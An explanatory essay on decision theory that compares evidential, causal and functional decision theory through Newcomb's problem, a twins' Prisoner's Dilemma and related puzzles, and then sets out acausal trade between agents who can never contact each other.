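# Acausal influence and what counts as part of an agent

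## Background: choices, causes and agents

An agent has acausal influence on a distant outcome when the outcome depends on the agent's choice without being caused by it, even indirectly. An agent here is anything that chooses among options based on what it wants, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Decision theorists, who study how an agent with given beliefs and wants ought to choose, disagree about whether acausal influence should affect a decision. Some of those who think it should also conclude that an agent can gain from events it will never reach, and even that those events may be part of the agent.

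The simplest case involves two people, Ruth and Vera, who sit in sealed rooms. They have never met and never will, and no signal passes between the rooms. They also reason identically, so given the same problem, they will work through the same considerations and reach the same answer. Each has the same form with two boxes and must tick one. Ruth cannot influence which box Vera ticks, but once Ruth has ticked the left-hand box, she can infer that Vera's choice is the same. May Ruth choose a box partly because of what that choice would tell her about Vera? Decision theorists have argued over versions of this question for more than fifty years.

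### Two readings of "if"

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. It need not be selfish. Ruth may attach utility to her bank balance, to her sister's health or to the birds on a planet she will never see. Since agents rarely know what an act will lead to, they rank acts by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An act with a 20% chance of an outcome worth 100 and an 80% chance of one worth 10 has an expected utility of 28.

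The difficulty is deciding which probabilities to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying raises his chance of passing. For each act, he needs the probabilities that hold *if* he does it, and that "if" can be read in two ways.

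Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes it as ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks how likely each outcome *o* is, given the news that she does act *a*, and picks the act that would be the best news:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about:

U(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × u(o)

Here u(o) is the utility of outcome o, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The letters V and U come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 distinguished an act's value as news from its effectiveness in getting the agent what she wants.

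The "do" in the second formula comes from work on causal graphs. A causal graph is a diagram in which nodes are variables (Ruth's tick, Vera's tick, the weather) and arrows show which variables directly affect which. A directed path is a chain of arrows followed from tail to head, and Ruth's choice can affect only the variables that a directed path from it reaches. In the graph of the sealed rooms, one node represents the way of reasoning that the two women share, with one arrow running to Ruth's choice and another to Vera's. No directed path links the two choices in either direction, so Vera's choice is a *disconnected node* relative to Ruth's, even though the shared node affects both.

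Intervening on a node means erasing every arrow that points into it, fixing its value from outside, and letting the effects follow the arrows that leave it. P(o | do(a)) is the probability of the outcome after that operation. Observing a node erases no arrows, so it can provide evidence about a common cause and, through that cause, about the cause's other effects. Ruth therefore learns about Vera if she conditions on her own tick, but not if she intervenes on it.

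Other versions of CDT don't use the "do" operator. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 that the weights should be probabilities of conditionals of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen". In 1981, David Lewis averaged over "dependency hypotheses", which are complete descriptions of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. These versions can give different answers in special cases, but they agree on the two problems below.

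### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced the conflict between the two rules to philosophy in 1969 with a puzzle he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed which she will do. The opaque box holds the million if the predictor guessed that she would take only that box, and is empty if the predictor guessed that she would take both. She knows all of this.

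| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars, and suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. The evidential formula gives taking one box an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000, and taking both boxes 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected utility whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

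In the graph for the causal formula, the agent's earlier state of mind affects both the prediction and her choice, and the prediction determines the contents of the box. No arrow leads from her choice back to the prediction, so intervening on the choice does not change the probability *p* that the box is full. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars on average, and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever the value of *p*, and the predictor's accuracy makes no difference.

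People who take one box tend to leave with a million, which is the main argument for one-boxing. Causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrational people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can also grant that a rational person would train herself beforehand to be a one-boxer, while maintaining that the act itself is a mistake. Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, finds the reply about rewarding irrationality suspect. An exam that gave marks only for wrong answers would penalize competent students, but Newcomb's agent hears about the rigging before she answers. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

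The best case for the causal side comes from medicine. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for liquorice and heart disease, and liquorice itself is harmless. Eating it is then bad news, because it suggests the agent has the gene, so by the evidential formula it seems the agent should abstain. But abstaining doesn't change whether the agent has the gene. Some evidentialists reply that a person who already notices the craving learns nothing more by giving in to it. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute. That seems right insofar as, in most of life, the act that would be good news also does some good, and the two rules recommend the same act.

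Drescher also gives a harder version, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if a simulation shows that the agent, on seeing a million dollars there, would take that box alone. Drescher says that an agent who sees the million should still leave the thousand, because if she were the sort of agent who took it, the million would not have been there. This also departs from ordinary EDT. An evidentialist who has already seen the million gains no further evidence of it by declining the thousand, so she takes both boxes.

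### The twins' dilemma

In the sealed rooms example, the boxes on the form are now labelled "cooperate" and "defect", and the payoffs, in units of utility, are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell gives Ruth's payoff first.

| | Vera cooperates | Vera defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ruth defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *r* be Ruth's probability that Vera cooperates. Since no directed path leads from Ruth's choice to Vera's, the causal formula uses the same *r* for both of Ruth's options. Cooperating is worth 3*r*, and defecting is worth 5*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + 4*r*. Defecting gets Ruth two units more if Vera cooperates and one more if she does not, so its expected advantage is 1 + *r*. Ruth therefore defects whatever she believes about Vera. Vera does the same, and each leaves with 1 where both could have had 3. A causal decision theorist can regret this outcome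 and still endorse defecting, because, given that Vera defected, Ruth would have got nothing by cooperating.

Let *q* be the probability that the two choices match. By the evidential formula, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*, so cooperating is better when *q* exceeds 5/7, about 71%. This threshold is much higher than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem, entirely because the payoffs differ. Drescher's talk has a dilemma that pays each player $99 for mutual cooperation and $1 for mutual defection; if only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the cooperator gets $0. A match rate just above 50.5% is enough there, so how similar two agents must be for their similarity to matter depends partly on the payoffs.

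Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the twins' dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the other player's choice replacing the prediction. He wrote that he would defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, thought that Lewis's own best points led to a conclusion Lewis refused to accept. Leslie imagines sitting opposite a computer replica of himself that copies his every gesture as a mirror would. Each of them has two buttons. The first earns a million minutes out of prison if both press it, and the second earns a thousand if both press it. Leslie finds it absurd to press the second on the ground that it earns more "whatever the replica does".

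He thinks the argument for defecting goes wrong by treating the two choices as "disconnected", meaning free to vary independently. He grants that they are disconnected *causally*, with no directed path from one to the other. To show the error, he replaces the replica with an actor who watches and imitates the player, with a small chance of a slip. The payoff table is unchanged and defecting still looks better in each column, but the player's press now causes the actor's, and nobody should defect. The example shows that comparing acts column by column is legitimate only if the columns are independent of the acts, a condition that the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imposes on any adequate decision table. But it leaves open which kind of independence is needed, since Lewis could accept everything about the actor and still say that only causal dependence spoils the comparison.

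Drescher's argument for cooperating relies on both players reasoning correctly, not on one imitating the other. One can predict what a good arithmetician will get for a sum by doing the sum oneself. Similarly, if Ruth and Vera both solve the same problem correctly, they will reach the same conclusion, so Ruth can cooperate for the sake of Vera's cooperating too. Drescher admits that this assumes both are perfectly rational and know it, and says he knows of no fully satisfactory treatment of people who fall short of this.

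The graphs so far don't show one difference between the twins and the liquorice-eater. Both cases have a common cause at the top, but the gene affects the eater whatever she thinks about liquorice, whereas Ruth and Vera share the thinking that leads to their choices. Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from this difference. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm is computed. The Alignment Forum's entry *Newcomb's Problem* describes a related theory whose causal model has a node for the algorithm's output, upstream of both the prediction and the act.

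### Correlated with, good for, part of

If Vera moved from the next room to a galaxy whose light will never reach Ruth, three relations might still hold between Ruth and what happens in that galaxy. These relations are easy to confuse.

Vera's choice may be *correlated* with Ruth's, so that each is evidence about the other. Vera's action may *benefit* Ruth. Vera, or some process in her, may be *part of* Ruth, and so inside the agent boundary, which separates what belongs to an agent from its environment.

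The payoff table doesn't show how Ruth benefits from Vera's cooperation. In the sealed rooms, somebody eventually hands Ruth her winnings, so an arrow runs from Vera's choice to Ruth's payoff, even though none runs to Ruth's decision. When Vera is in the far galaxy, nobody can deliver anything to Ruth, so Ruth can gain from what Vera does only if she wants certain things to happen there and they do.

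None of the three guarantees the others. If twins tick the same box on a form that pays nobody, their choices are correlated, but neither twin is better off. If Ruth hopes that some distant ocean is full of life, and one is, she has what she wanted, even though none of her choices is evidence about it. Her spleen is part of her on any ordinary view, but it gives her no evidence about Vera.

Leslie's opening example illustrates the difference between being correlated with an agent and being part of one. He walks across a plain, puts his hand to what looks like a giant mirror, and feels flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and the hand belongs to his double. When he throws a stone at a bird, the double throws one too, and a second bird dies. He can ensure that second death just by throwing his own stone. He calls this power "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as causation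 for getting things done. Although their actions are perfectly correlated, he says the hand that throws the second stone is "my double's hand, not mine", and he has thrown only one stone.

It is uncertain who first used the word "acausal" for such dependences. The LessWrong forum's entry *Acausal Trade* credits Drescher with an ethical system called "acausal subjunctive morality", a development of what Douglas Hofstadter had called superrationality. Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) defends cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma as a matter of "acausal self-interest". "Acausal trade" is an exchange without contact, in which each party benefits the other because it has reasoned about the other. It extends the idea beyond twins to agents who may have little in common.

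When we use the term "self-interest" in that setting, we assume that we already know where the self ends. Theories of personal identity, which say what makes someone the same person at different times, were mostly developed for a single body with a single history, but Ruth's case involves two bodies and two histories. Suppose that Ruth's choice does bear on what Vera does, and that Ruth gains by it. Is Vera a benefactor Ruth will never meet, or is she part of Ruth in some sense that matters for how Ruth should choose? The second answer covers several different claims, about algorithms, causal graphs, copies and groups, and people who defend one of them often don't accept the others.

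## How a choice can bear on events it does not cause

If Ruth's choice has some bearing on Vera's, it matters whether Vera is part of Ruth or only her benefactor. Decision theorists have proposed three links that could connect the two choices without a signal: the choices may be correlated, they may come from the same computation, or one woman may have predicted the other's choice. The twins' choices are correlated and also come from the same computation, so cases that have one link but lack another are a better test of which link matters.

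### Correlation

For an evidentialist, correlation is enough, and Ruth cooperates if the chance that Vera's choice matches hers is above 5/7. That threshold assumes that a match is equally likely whichever box Ruth ticks, which need not be true. Let *c* be the probability that Vera cooperates given that Ruth does, and *d* the probability that Vera cooperates given that Ruth defects. Cooperating is then worth 3*c* and defecting 1 + 4*d*, so Ruth should cooperate only if

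3c > 1 + 4d

Suppose a printer's error has put a tick beside "cooperate" on Vera's form and on every earlier form. If Ruth has always cooperated, her record of matching is perfect. But *c* and *d* are both 1, so Ruth gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, and even an evidentialist defects. Rearranging the inequality shows that *c* must exceed *d* by more than (1 + *d*)/3. Vera must therefore be at least 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate if Ruth cooperates than if Ruth defects, and the required gap grows with *d*.

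The liquorice case suggested that some correlations shouldn't count, but evidentialists replied that the craving is already all the evidence there is. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a blackmail case in which this reply doesn't help. A householder hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true and drafts a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. He explains all this in the letter, which she has just received.

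Given the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that the house is sound, and refusing that it is infested. An evidentialist therefore pays, however well she knows her own mind. But paying does not affect whether there are termites. If the chance of an infestation is 1%, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and people who would refuse lose $10,000. The householder's disposition determines whether the letter comes when the house is sound or when it is infested, and the only other thing it affects that she cares about is the $1,000.

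In their second case, an agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she believes that she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her. By the evidential formula, she therefore takes the $1, which keeps her belief accurate. This case is less convincing than the blackmail case because it depends on her having an odd belief about herself, and an evidentialist can ask how she came to have it.

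### Superrationality

Vera's choice seems to depend on Ruth's in a way that termites don't. Douglas Hofstadter informally explained the difference in *Scientific American* in 1983. He called players superrational if they are rational and assume that the other players are superrational too, so that all of them will give the same answer to the same problem. Superrational players therefore ignore the outcomes in which they choose differently. Ruth compares the 3 she gets if both cooperate with the 1 she gets if both defect, and she cooperates. Against an ordinary player she would defect, because she would have no reason to expect that player to reach the same answer. Hofstadter thought that the same logic leads Ruth and Vera to the same answer, not that Ruth's decision makes Vera cooperate.

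Superrational players who follow the same procedure needn't all act the same way. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, a trillionaire writes to twenty people and offers a billion dollars to anyone who sends him a telegram, provided that exactly one of them does. They cannot communicate. If they all reason alike and each decides whether to send without randomizing, the trillionaire gets twenty telegrams or none, and nobody wins the money. The superrational answer is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on 1, which gives a chance of about 38% that exactly one telegram arrives. Given that everyone will roll, whether one person sends a telegram is no evidence about whether anyone else does.

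Hofstadter's idea of superrationality works best when the players are in the same position. If they have different options or payoffs, it is unclear what "the same answer" would be, and there is no agreed way to extend the idea to such games.

### Shared computation

Functional decision theory replaces the assumption of identical answers with a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. A mathematical function, such as addition, gives one output for each input. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on it. Suppose humans and aliens discover arithmetic independently and build calculators on opposite sides of the universe. Anyone who sees one calculator display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can infer what the other will display for the same sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not related in this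 way, because the alien calculator would still be pink if the human manufacturer had chosen green.

An agent who follows FDT needs a probability distribution P and a graph G. Besides nodes for physical events, the graph has nodes for the outputs of functions, including the agent's own decision procedure. When she has observed *x*, the value of each option *a* is

W(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × u(o)

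and she takes the option with the highest value. W is only a label, to go with V and U. FDT(P, G, x) inside the "do" is the node in her model that represents what her procedure outputs when its inputs are P, G and *x*. There is some self-reference in this, since she is running that same procedure, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she can name the output without already knowing what it is. Otherwise the formula is the same as the causal one. Under CDT, Ruth intervenes on her physical act of ticking a box. Under FDT, she intervenes on the output of the reasoning that leads to the tick.

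Yudkowsky and Soares draw the graph for Newcomb's problem. For the twins, it would look like this:

```
        output of the algorithm
            /            \
           v              v
     Ruth's tick      Vera's tick
            \            /
             v          v
            Ruth's payoff
```

If Ruth sets the top node to "cooperate", both women cooperate and she gets 3. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets 1. She therefore cooperates. Vera's tick is still a disconnected node relative to Ruth's, but a directed path does reach it from the node that Ruth now treats as her decision. (Whether two people who share an algorithm are one agent is a separate question.)

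Ruth might be unsure whether Vera runs the same algorithm. Let *s* be the probability that she does. If she does not, let *r* be the probability that she cooperates, whatever Ruth's algorithm outputs. Cooperating is worth 3*s* + 3*r*(1 − *s*) and defecting is worth *s* + (1 + 4*r*)(1 − *s*), so Ruth should cooperate when

2s > (1 + r)(1 − s)

If the alternative is that Vera tosses a coin, *r* is 1/2 and *s* must exceed 3/7, about 43%. This agrees with the evidential threshold. If Vera has a 3/7 chance of running Ruth's algorithm and otherwise tosses a coin, she will match Ruth's choice with probability 5/7. EDT and FDT agree here because the shared computation accounts for all of the correlation. In the blackmail case, none of the correlation comes from a shared computation, because termites don't compute anything. When the householder supposes that her procedure outputs "pay", she changes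 her estimate of whether the letter would have come but not of whether she has termites, so under FDT she refuses.

It is hard to say what supposing a different output means. If Ruth's function outputs "cooperate" for this problem, it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. To evaluate defecting, she has to suppose something mathematically impossible and work out what else would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They add that mathematicians seem to reason this way when they work out what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsity may well be a contradiction. The philosopher William MacAskill is more doubtful. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he refers to an argument that no probability function could do what FDT requires, because any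 probability function assigns probability 1 to every logical truth.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid part of the problem by assuming that the agent already has the graph. Causal decision theorists make a similar assumption, but the computer scientist Judea Pearl has worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment. Nobody has worked out how to infer graphs of subjunctive dependence. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), say that a full specification of FDT would need a theory of "logical counterfactuals and algorithmic similarity". They don't think the standard puzzles require one, which is fair, because the puzzle descriptions include who is similar to whom.

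### Prediction

Newcomb's predictor need not resemble the agent. If Ruth is choosing between the boxes, the predictor might be much cleverer than she is and might have made the prediction years ago. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the predictor has built some representation of Ruth, such as a mental model, a page of notes or a computer simulation, and has worked out what it would do. This representation is something like a twin of Ruth. In the graph, the prediction takes the place of Vera's tick. If Ruth's procedure outputs "one box", the opaque box is probably full, and if it outputs "both boxes", the opaque box is probably empty. Her expected winnings are the same as an evidentialist's, but she calculates them by intervening on a node in the graph rather than by treating her act as evidence.

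Whether Ruth should take one box can depend on how the predictor works. Suppose the predictor has never thought about Ruth's reasoning but knows of a gene that most one-boxers have, and fills the box for anyone who carries it. Her record could be just as good. Under FDT, this predictor is no different from the gene for liquorice, and Ruth should take both boxes. An evidentialist should take one box if doing so would still be evidence that she has the gene. Most predictions people make about each other lie between the gene test and the simulation. A friend who expects Ruth to want the window seat may be remembering past journeys, imagining what Ruth would think, or both. The definition of subjunctive dependence doesn't settle how much of that counts as computing Ruth's function.

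One argument that even a causalist should take prediction into account works only for someone who already accepts that the prediction depends on the choice in the relevant sense. The argument divides the possibilities by whether the predictor is right or wrong about Ruth. If the predictor is right, taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. If the predictor is wrong, taking one box pays nothing and taking both pays $1,001,000. The predictor is right 99% of the time, so the argument concludes that Ruth should take one box. A causalist won't accept this division, because by the causalist's standards Ruth's act *affects* whether the predictor is right. If the opaque box is already full, for example, the predictor will turn out to be right if Ruth takes one box and wrong if she takes both. Leslie complained that the argument for defecting treats two choices as independent when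 they aren't, and the causalist can make the same complaint about this argument for one-boxing.

### Which node the agent changes

The three theories can be described as operations on the same kind of graph. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives each ordinary variable a second node, called its mechanism, which sets how that variable responds to the others. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, or policy, which specifies what she would do for each possible observation. In Newcomb's problem, D is Ruth's decision and D̃ is her rule. Arrows run from D̃ to D and from D̃ to the mechanism of the prediction, which has an arrow to the prediction itself. The decision and the prediction both have arrows to her payoff.

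Under EDT, Ruth *conditions* on D. Her decision is evidence about her rule, and her rule is evidence about the prediction, so she takes one box. Under CDT, she *intervenes* on D, which cuts the arrow from D̃. Her decision is then no evidence about her rule or the prediction, so she takes both boxes. Under FDT, she intervenes on D̃, which affects her payoff through both her decision and the prediction, so she takes one box.

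We can understand an intervention on Ruth's rule in the twins' dilemma in two ways. MacDermott and colleagues imagine the twins as programs with identical source code, which a compiler turns into a policy for each. We can intervene on the compiled policy of just one program. The source code is then a common cause of two separate policies, and changing Ruth's does not change Vera's. Or we can suppose that the same source code compiles differently everywhere, so the model has an arrow from Ruth's rule to Vera's. MacDermott and colleagues call the first kind of model causal and the second logical-causal.

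An agent can also choose a whole rule without taking account of what she has observed, which makes her "updateless". Combining these options gives six theories, which MacDermott and colleagues compare on three problems:

| Theory | Operation | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the decision and observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervene on the decision, causal model | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
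| Updateful FDT | Intervene on the decision, logical-causal model | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Condition on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervene on the rule, causal model | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervene on the rule, logical-causal model | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The updateless CDT row is the most informative. An agent who follows this theory takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because the predictor's forecast is a physical effect of the rule she follows. She still defects against her twin, because her twin's rule isn't an effect of hers. So prediction can matter to an agent who believes only in ordinary causation, if she chooses rules rather than single acts. Choosing rules doesn't explain cooperation between twins. If Ruth and Vera are in different galaxies and neither has studied the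 other, Ruth needs either evidential reasoning or the logical-causal model to have a reason to cooperate.

Each theory also requires a different kind of knowledge. An evidentialist can watch similar agents face the problem and record what they do and what they get. A causalist can run an experiment that assigns acts at random, provided the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. MacDermott and colleagues say they don't know how a follower of FDT could, even in principle, learn what she needs to know. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it requires knowing only correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers already consider poorly defined.

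### Managing the news

A causalist could accept everything in the table and still deny that Ruth has any influence on Vera. Lewis objected in 1981 that evidential decision theory amounts to managing the news. If Ruth cooperates because it would be a good sign about Vera, she has arranged to receive good news without doing anything to make it true. Ruth would have got more by defecting, whatever Vera has done.

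Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the last step begs the question. They argue that imagining Ruth defecting while Vera still cooperates is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Every theory has its own account of what to hold fixed, and therefore of when one option is better than another "whatever happens". Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge theories by how much utility they tend to achieve, but that standard is no more neutral. MacAskill says that "amount of utility achieved" is underspecified. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz maintains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both transparent boxes is rational even though people who take one usually end up richer. Most specialists seem unpersuaded by FDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a hostile essay, claims that the theory has only a handful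 of academic adherents.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has a case against the causalist, "betting on the past", that doesn't involve a predictor or a twin. Suppose that Ruth is certain that the world is deterministic, so that the past and the laws of nature settle everything she does. She must take one of two bets on a proposition P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
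| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause Ruth to take Bet 2 now. Since P is about the past, she cannot causally affect whether it is true, and Bet 1 is better by $9 either way, so a causalist takes Bet 1. But everyone knows in advance that anyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1, because P is then false, and that anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1, because P is then true.

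This is awkward for Lewis's objection, because Ruth's "news" is about whether she will win the bet she is making. The causalist also cannot complain that someone has set out to reward irrational people, since nobody has looked into Ruth's character. A causalist might set the case aside on the grounds that determinism leaves Ruth only one bet she can really take, and so nothing to compare, but that reasoning would apply equally to every choice in a deterministic world. The causalist might instead stand by Bet 1 and accept losing the dollar. FDT seems to favour Bet 2. Whether a given past leads to Bet 2 depends on what Ruth's reasoning outputs, so she can suppose a different output, and with it a different truth value for P, without supposing a different past.

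Yudkowsky and Soares give a related argument based on an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. In their version, Death has perfectly predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and she values survival at $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so the more confident she is that she'll stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, proposes that she settle on the probabilities at which the two options look equally good, here 50.05% for staying and 49.95% for fleeing.

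Someone now offers to sell her, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. If she lets the coin decide, she has a 50% chance of surviving. But she already calculates as though she had about that chance without the coin, so she refuses to pay, even though she knows that she will die if she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Ahmed with raising similar concerns. It is hard to see what the causalist gains here by holding Death's location fixed, although it doesn't follow that the agent *influences* where Death goes. Both sides agree about the physics and about what the agent should expect, but they disagree about which facts she should hold fixed when she compares her options.

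### An alien algorithm

In the blackmail case, there is correlation without shared computation, and the correlation seems irrelevant. In other cases, such correlation is harder to dismiss. Suppose that Ruth plays the twins' dilemma against an alien. All she knows about it is that its algorithm is completely different from hers and that, in this problem, it will make the same choice as she does with probability 0.9. By the evidential formula, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. Cooperating does seem right, but it is unclear how FDT could recommend it.

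One answer is that what matters is what the alien's algorithm does, not how it works, which is why the theory is called *functional* decision theory. If Ruth could verify that the alien would act as she does, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection would be possible, and she would choose the better of the two. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that two calculators can differ in design and still give the same answers.

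The objection is that this goes beyond the definition of subjunctive dependence, which requires the two systems to compute the same function. Ruth knows only that the alien's choice is likely to match hers. She can ask what the alien would do if she cooperated and if she defected, but every decision theorist asks that, and they disagree about what the question means. If she answers with conditional probabilities, she is using EDT, and if she considers only what her act would cause, she is using CDT and will defect.

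In the LessWrong discussion *I want to review FDT; are my criticisms legitimate?*, one participant raises a similar problem about functions that are correlated but not equivalent. Another suggests treating the correlation as uncertainty about whether the functions are equivalent. This would work for some aliens. An alien that has an 80% chance of computing Ruth's function, and otherwise tosses a coin, will match her choice 90% of the time. Since 80% is well above the threshold of 3/7, Ruth should cooperate under FDT as well. But the 90% might instead be how often the alien agrees with her across all the problems anyone has given them, with most of the disagreements being about dilemmas like this one. In that case she can infer very little from the figure about what the alien will do now.

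It is also unclear what equivalence should mean. If two functions are equivalent for Ruth's purposes whenever they give the same output for this one problem, then a form with "cooperate" already printed on it is equivalent to Ruth whenever she cooperates. If they must give the same output for every possible problem, then Ruth and Vera compute different functions even if they differ only over what to have for lunch. A useful definition would fall somewhere in between. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, acknowledges that MacAskill and other critics have raised this problem, and proposes a version of FDT that leaves sameness undefined. That may be good enough for exact copies, but an agent in another galaxy is likely to be more like the alien than like Vera. An evidentialist can reason about such an agent if she can estimate how likely it is to choose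 as she does, whereas a follower of FDT also has to decide whether their algorithms are similar enough to count as the same.

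## Acausal trade: exchange with an agent one cannot contact

Ruth and Vera can cooperate without contact because they reason alike. Most agents in other galaxies, if there are any, won't be anybody's twin, and they may want quite different things. Some writers think such strangers could still trade. Each would help the other because it had worked out that the other helps only those who would help in return. They are linked by prediction, as in Newcomb's problem, but here each party predicts the other without ever having observed it.

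Suppose Ruth owns a quarry and wants oceans everywhere to be full of life. Omar lives in a galaxy that no signal from her will ever reach. He wants there to be tall stone towers, wherever they are, and his house overlooks a barren ocean. Ruth could easily build a tower, and Omar could easily seed the ocean with life, but neither cares about what the other wants. If Ruth built the tower and Omar seeded the ocean, both would have more of what they want, although neither would ever find out.

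### From a guess to a policy

Before she builds anything, Ruth must infer that somebody like Omar may exist. She has no direct evidence of him, so she has to reason from how many planets there are, how often life arises on them and how often it produces creatures that plan. She must then infer what he values, which is harder. Many kinds of creature would probably want to survive and control resources, but astronomy wouldn't tell her that he likes towers. She must also infer how he makes decisions, because he is a trading partner only if he makes his help depend on hers. If she gets this far, she can adopt a policy of helping those who would help her. Omar has to make the same inferences about somebody like Ruth. If he has never considered quarry owners who like oceans, she gets nothing in return for her tower.

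In a 2017 series of posts on *Acausal Trade*, Stuart Armstrong simplifies the situation to a model with *N* separate rooms. The agent in room *i* exists with probability *p*ᵢ and wants to maximize a utility function *u*ᵢ. Each agent acts only in its own room, where it can lower its own utility to raise another agent's. The agents never meet, may not know how many rooms there are, and may be unsure what the others want.

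Armstrong leaves out infinite worlds because it is unclear how to rank outcomes across infinitely many rooms. He also leaves out negotiation, and stipulates that a fair deal benefits both parties equally. He excludes deals "before existence", in which Ruth would owe something to Omar because she might have been Omar. If agents honoured such deals, they might all maximize one universal utility function, even on behalf of agents who don't exist. Ruth seems to have little reason to accept such a bargain once she knows who she is.

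### When giving pays

Let each party be able to give up 1 unit of utility to provide the other with 3. Each cell gives Ruth's payoff first.

| | Omar gives | Omar does not give |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth gives | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Ruth does not give | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. Let *c* be the probability that Omar gives if Ruth does, and *d* the probability that he gives if she doesn't. Giving is worth 3*c* − 1 to her and not giving is worth 3*d*, so she should give only if

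c − d > 1/3

The gap that Ruth needs here is always a third, because giving lowers her utility by 1 unit whatever Omar does. In the twins' game, the gap she needed grew with *d*. She also doesn't need to compare her utility with Omar's, since both the loss and the gain are in her own units.

A high *c* is not enough to make giving worthwhile. Suppose Omar is 60% likely to give if she does and 20% likely if she doesn't. Giving is then worth 0.8 and not giving 0.6, so she builds the tower. If the figures are instead 95% and 70%, Omar is far more likely to give than in the first case, but giving is worth 1.85 and not giving 2.1, so she doesn't build it.

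In the extreme case, Omar would seed the ocean whatever Ruth did, perhaps because he has come to like fish. Both probabilities are then 1, and Ruth gets 3 by doing nothing and 2 by building, so his help gives her no reason to build in return. She might still want to build the tower out of gratitude, but then she cares about Omar's wants for their own sake and isn't trading. Someone might count Omar as part of Ruth because he benefits her, but they couldn't justify this by appealing to acausal influence, since his help doesn't depend on anything she does.

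Whether *c* and *d* differ at all depends on one's decision theory. A causalist sets them equal, since a tower here has no effects over there. For an evidentialist they differ if Ruth's giving is evidence that Omar gives, and under FDT they differ only insofar as Omar has worked out what her algorithm does. Choosing rules rather than acts, which led a causalist to take one box in Newcomb's problem, doesn't help here, because nothing about Ruth has ever reached Omar. (Caspar Oesterheld argues for cooperating with distant agents simply because they are similar enough for their choices to be correlated with one's own, which requires no modelling of anyone in particular.)

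### Meeting afterwards

The twins in the sealed rooms were out of contact only while they were choosing. Armstrong distinguishes a copy in the next room, whom the agent will deal with later, from a copy in the next universe. He calls trade "fully" acausal only when the agents will never interact.

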